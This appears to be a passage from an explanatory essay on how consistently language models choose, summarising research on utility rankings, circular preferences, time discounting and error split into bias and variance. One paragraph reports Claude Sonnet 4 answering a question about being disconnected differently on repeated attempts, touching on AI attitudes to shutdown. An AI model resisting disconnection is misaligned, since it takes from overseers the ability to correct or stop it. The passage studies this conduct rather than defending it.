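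There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so they asked about only some of them and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average. If outcome *x* has average utility μ*x* and variance σ*x*², and *y* has μ*y* and σ*y*², the probability of choosing *x* is

Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)],

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. When this formula predicts a model's choices well, they are close to what a single ranking with some random variation would produce.

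It predicted the choices of larger models better. The researchers also checked random groups of three outcomes for circular preferences. Choosing by coin flip would make a quarter of the groups circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were.

These results favour something like a unified chooser, as measured by inconsistent choice. The models had not rewritten themselves, as Omohundro's systems would, and the researchers suspect that the training data made their preferences similar. Even a low rate of inconsistency can leave many circular preferences. There are about 20.7 million possible groups of three among 500 outcomes, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean roughly 200,000 of them.

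A common worry about such tests is that a model's preferences may depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a model chooses *x* 90 per cent of the time when *x* comes first and 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 60 per cent, which looks like a mild preference for *x* and hides the much larger effect of order. A model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between all outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers deliberately, because people's choices also vary with wording, and they report that larger models answered more consistently when the same comparison took a different form. The problem is therefore less serious for larger models, but an orderly set of averages doesn't show that each answer came from a stable ranking.

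The ranking also predicted models' choices less well when they could answer freely. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility a little over 60 per cent of the time.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about consistency over time. Models chose between $1,000 immediately and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic discounting curve, the pattern that can make people change their minds as a date approaches. The curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

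A model with such a curve might take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, but choose the $1,500 if both payments were delayed by five more years. The experiment didn't test for this reversal, since one of the options was always immediate. A model might have very few circular preferences at any one time and still be inconsistent in this way.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Models can also give different answers to essentially the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error comes from this variation and how much from making the same mistake every time. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included software repair and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety.

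Their method divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. If the right answer is 10 and a model answers 6 every time, its average squared error is 16 and all of it is bias. If the model answers 4 half the time and 16 the other half, its average is exactly right, and its error of 36 is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of this sum that suits probabilities.)

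On every task, this share was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions tend to need longer reasoning, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

Variance made up a smaller share of error in larger Qwen3 models on easy questions, but on the hardest ones its share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise even when a model becomes less erratic, if squared bias falls faster than variance. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.3, variance makes up half its error. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15 has a share of 75 per cent, although its variance is half as large.

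Averaging several attempts helped a lot. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* but leaves the bias unchanged. With a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.6, variance makes up 75 per cent of the error in a single answer, but only about 9 per cent in an average of 32. A system that acts in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

This also explains why the two papers don't contradict each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that average preferences are orderly in large models, and Hägele and colleagues measured how far individual answers stray from the average. A model's preferences can be orderly on average even if its individual answers vary widely. The tasks also differed, since choosing "A" or "B" takes far less reasoning than repairing software. All the models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025, and companies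 have since released much more capable ones, which may not follow the same trends.

Variable answers are a form of inconsistent choice, but they are poor evidence of competing aims, because a system with only one objective can also produce them. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on a single objective, which was to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so most of the remaining error was variance.

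When researchers repeated a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. These answers don't show that the model wanted two things at once, and they are no evidence that it felt a struggle. A person who answered this way might well be torn, but models choose their words partly at random, and small random differences early in a long piece of reasoning can lead to different conclusions.

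### Written principles that recommend different acts

Developers often give a model written principles, and these can conflict. An assistant that should be both honest and kind may have to weigh one against the other when a user asks for its opinion of a bad poem. It can still choose consistently, for example by always giving an honest opinion gently. Its choices are inconsistent if it praises the poem on some attempts and criticises it on others. To show that it contained opposed sub-agents, researchers would need evidence from inside the model, such as two parts that each became more active to cancel the other's effect.

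If designers ranked the principles strictly, the ranking would have the same fault as fixed priorities among an animal's drives. An assistant that always put honesty above kindness would cause any amount of distress to avoid the slightest inaccuracy. An assistant would probably do better to weigh the two principles against each other, as the bird weighed food against danger, and to keep their relative weight steady.

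Researchers could test this by asking the assistant for its opinion of the same poem thirty times in each of several wordings. If adding only "please" to the request made the assistant much kinder, its weighting would be inconsistent. If it was kinder because the poet was six years old, it would be responding to a real difference, like the starving bird that accepted more danger for food.
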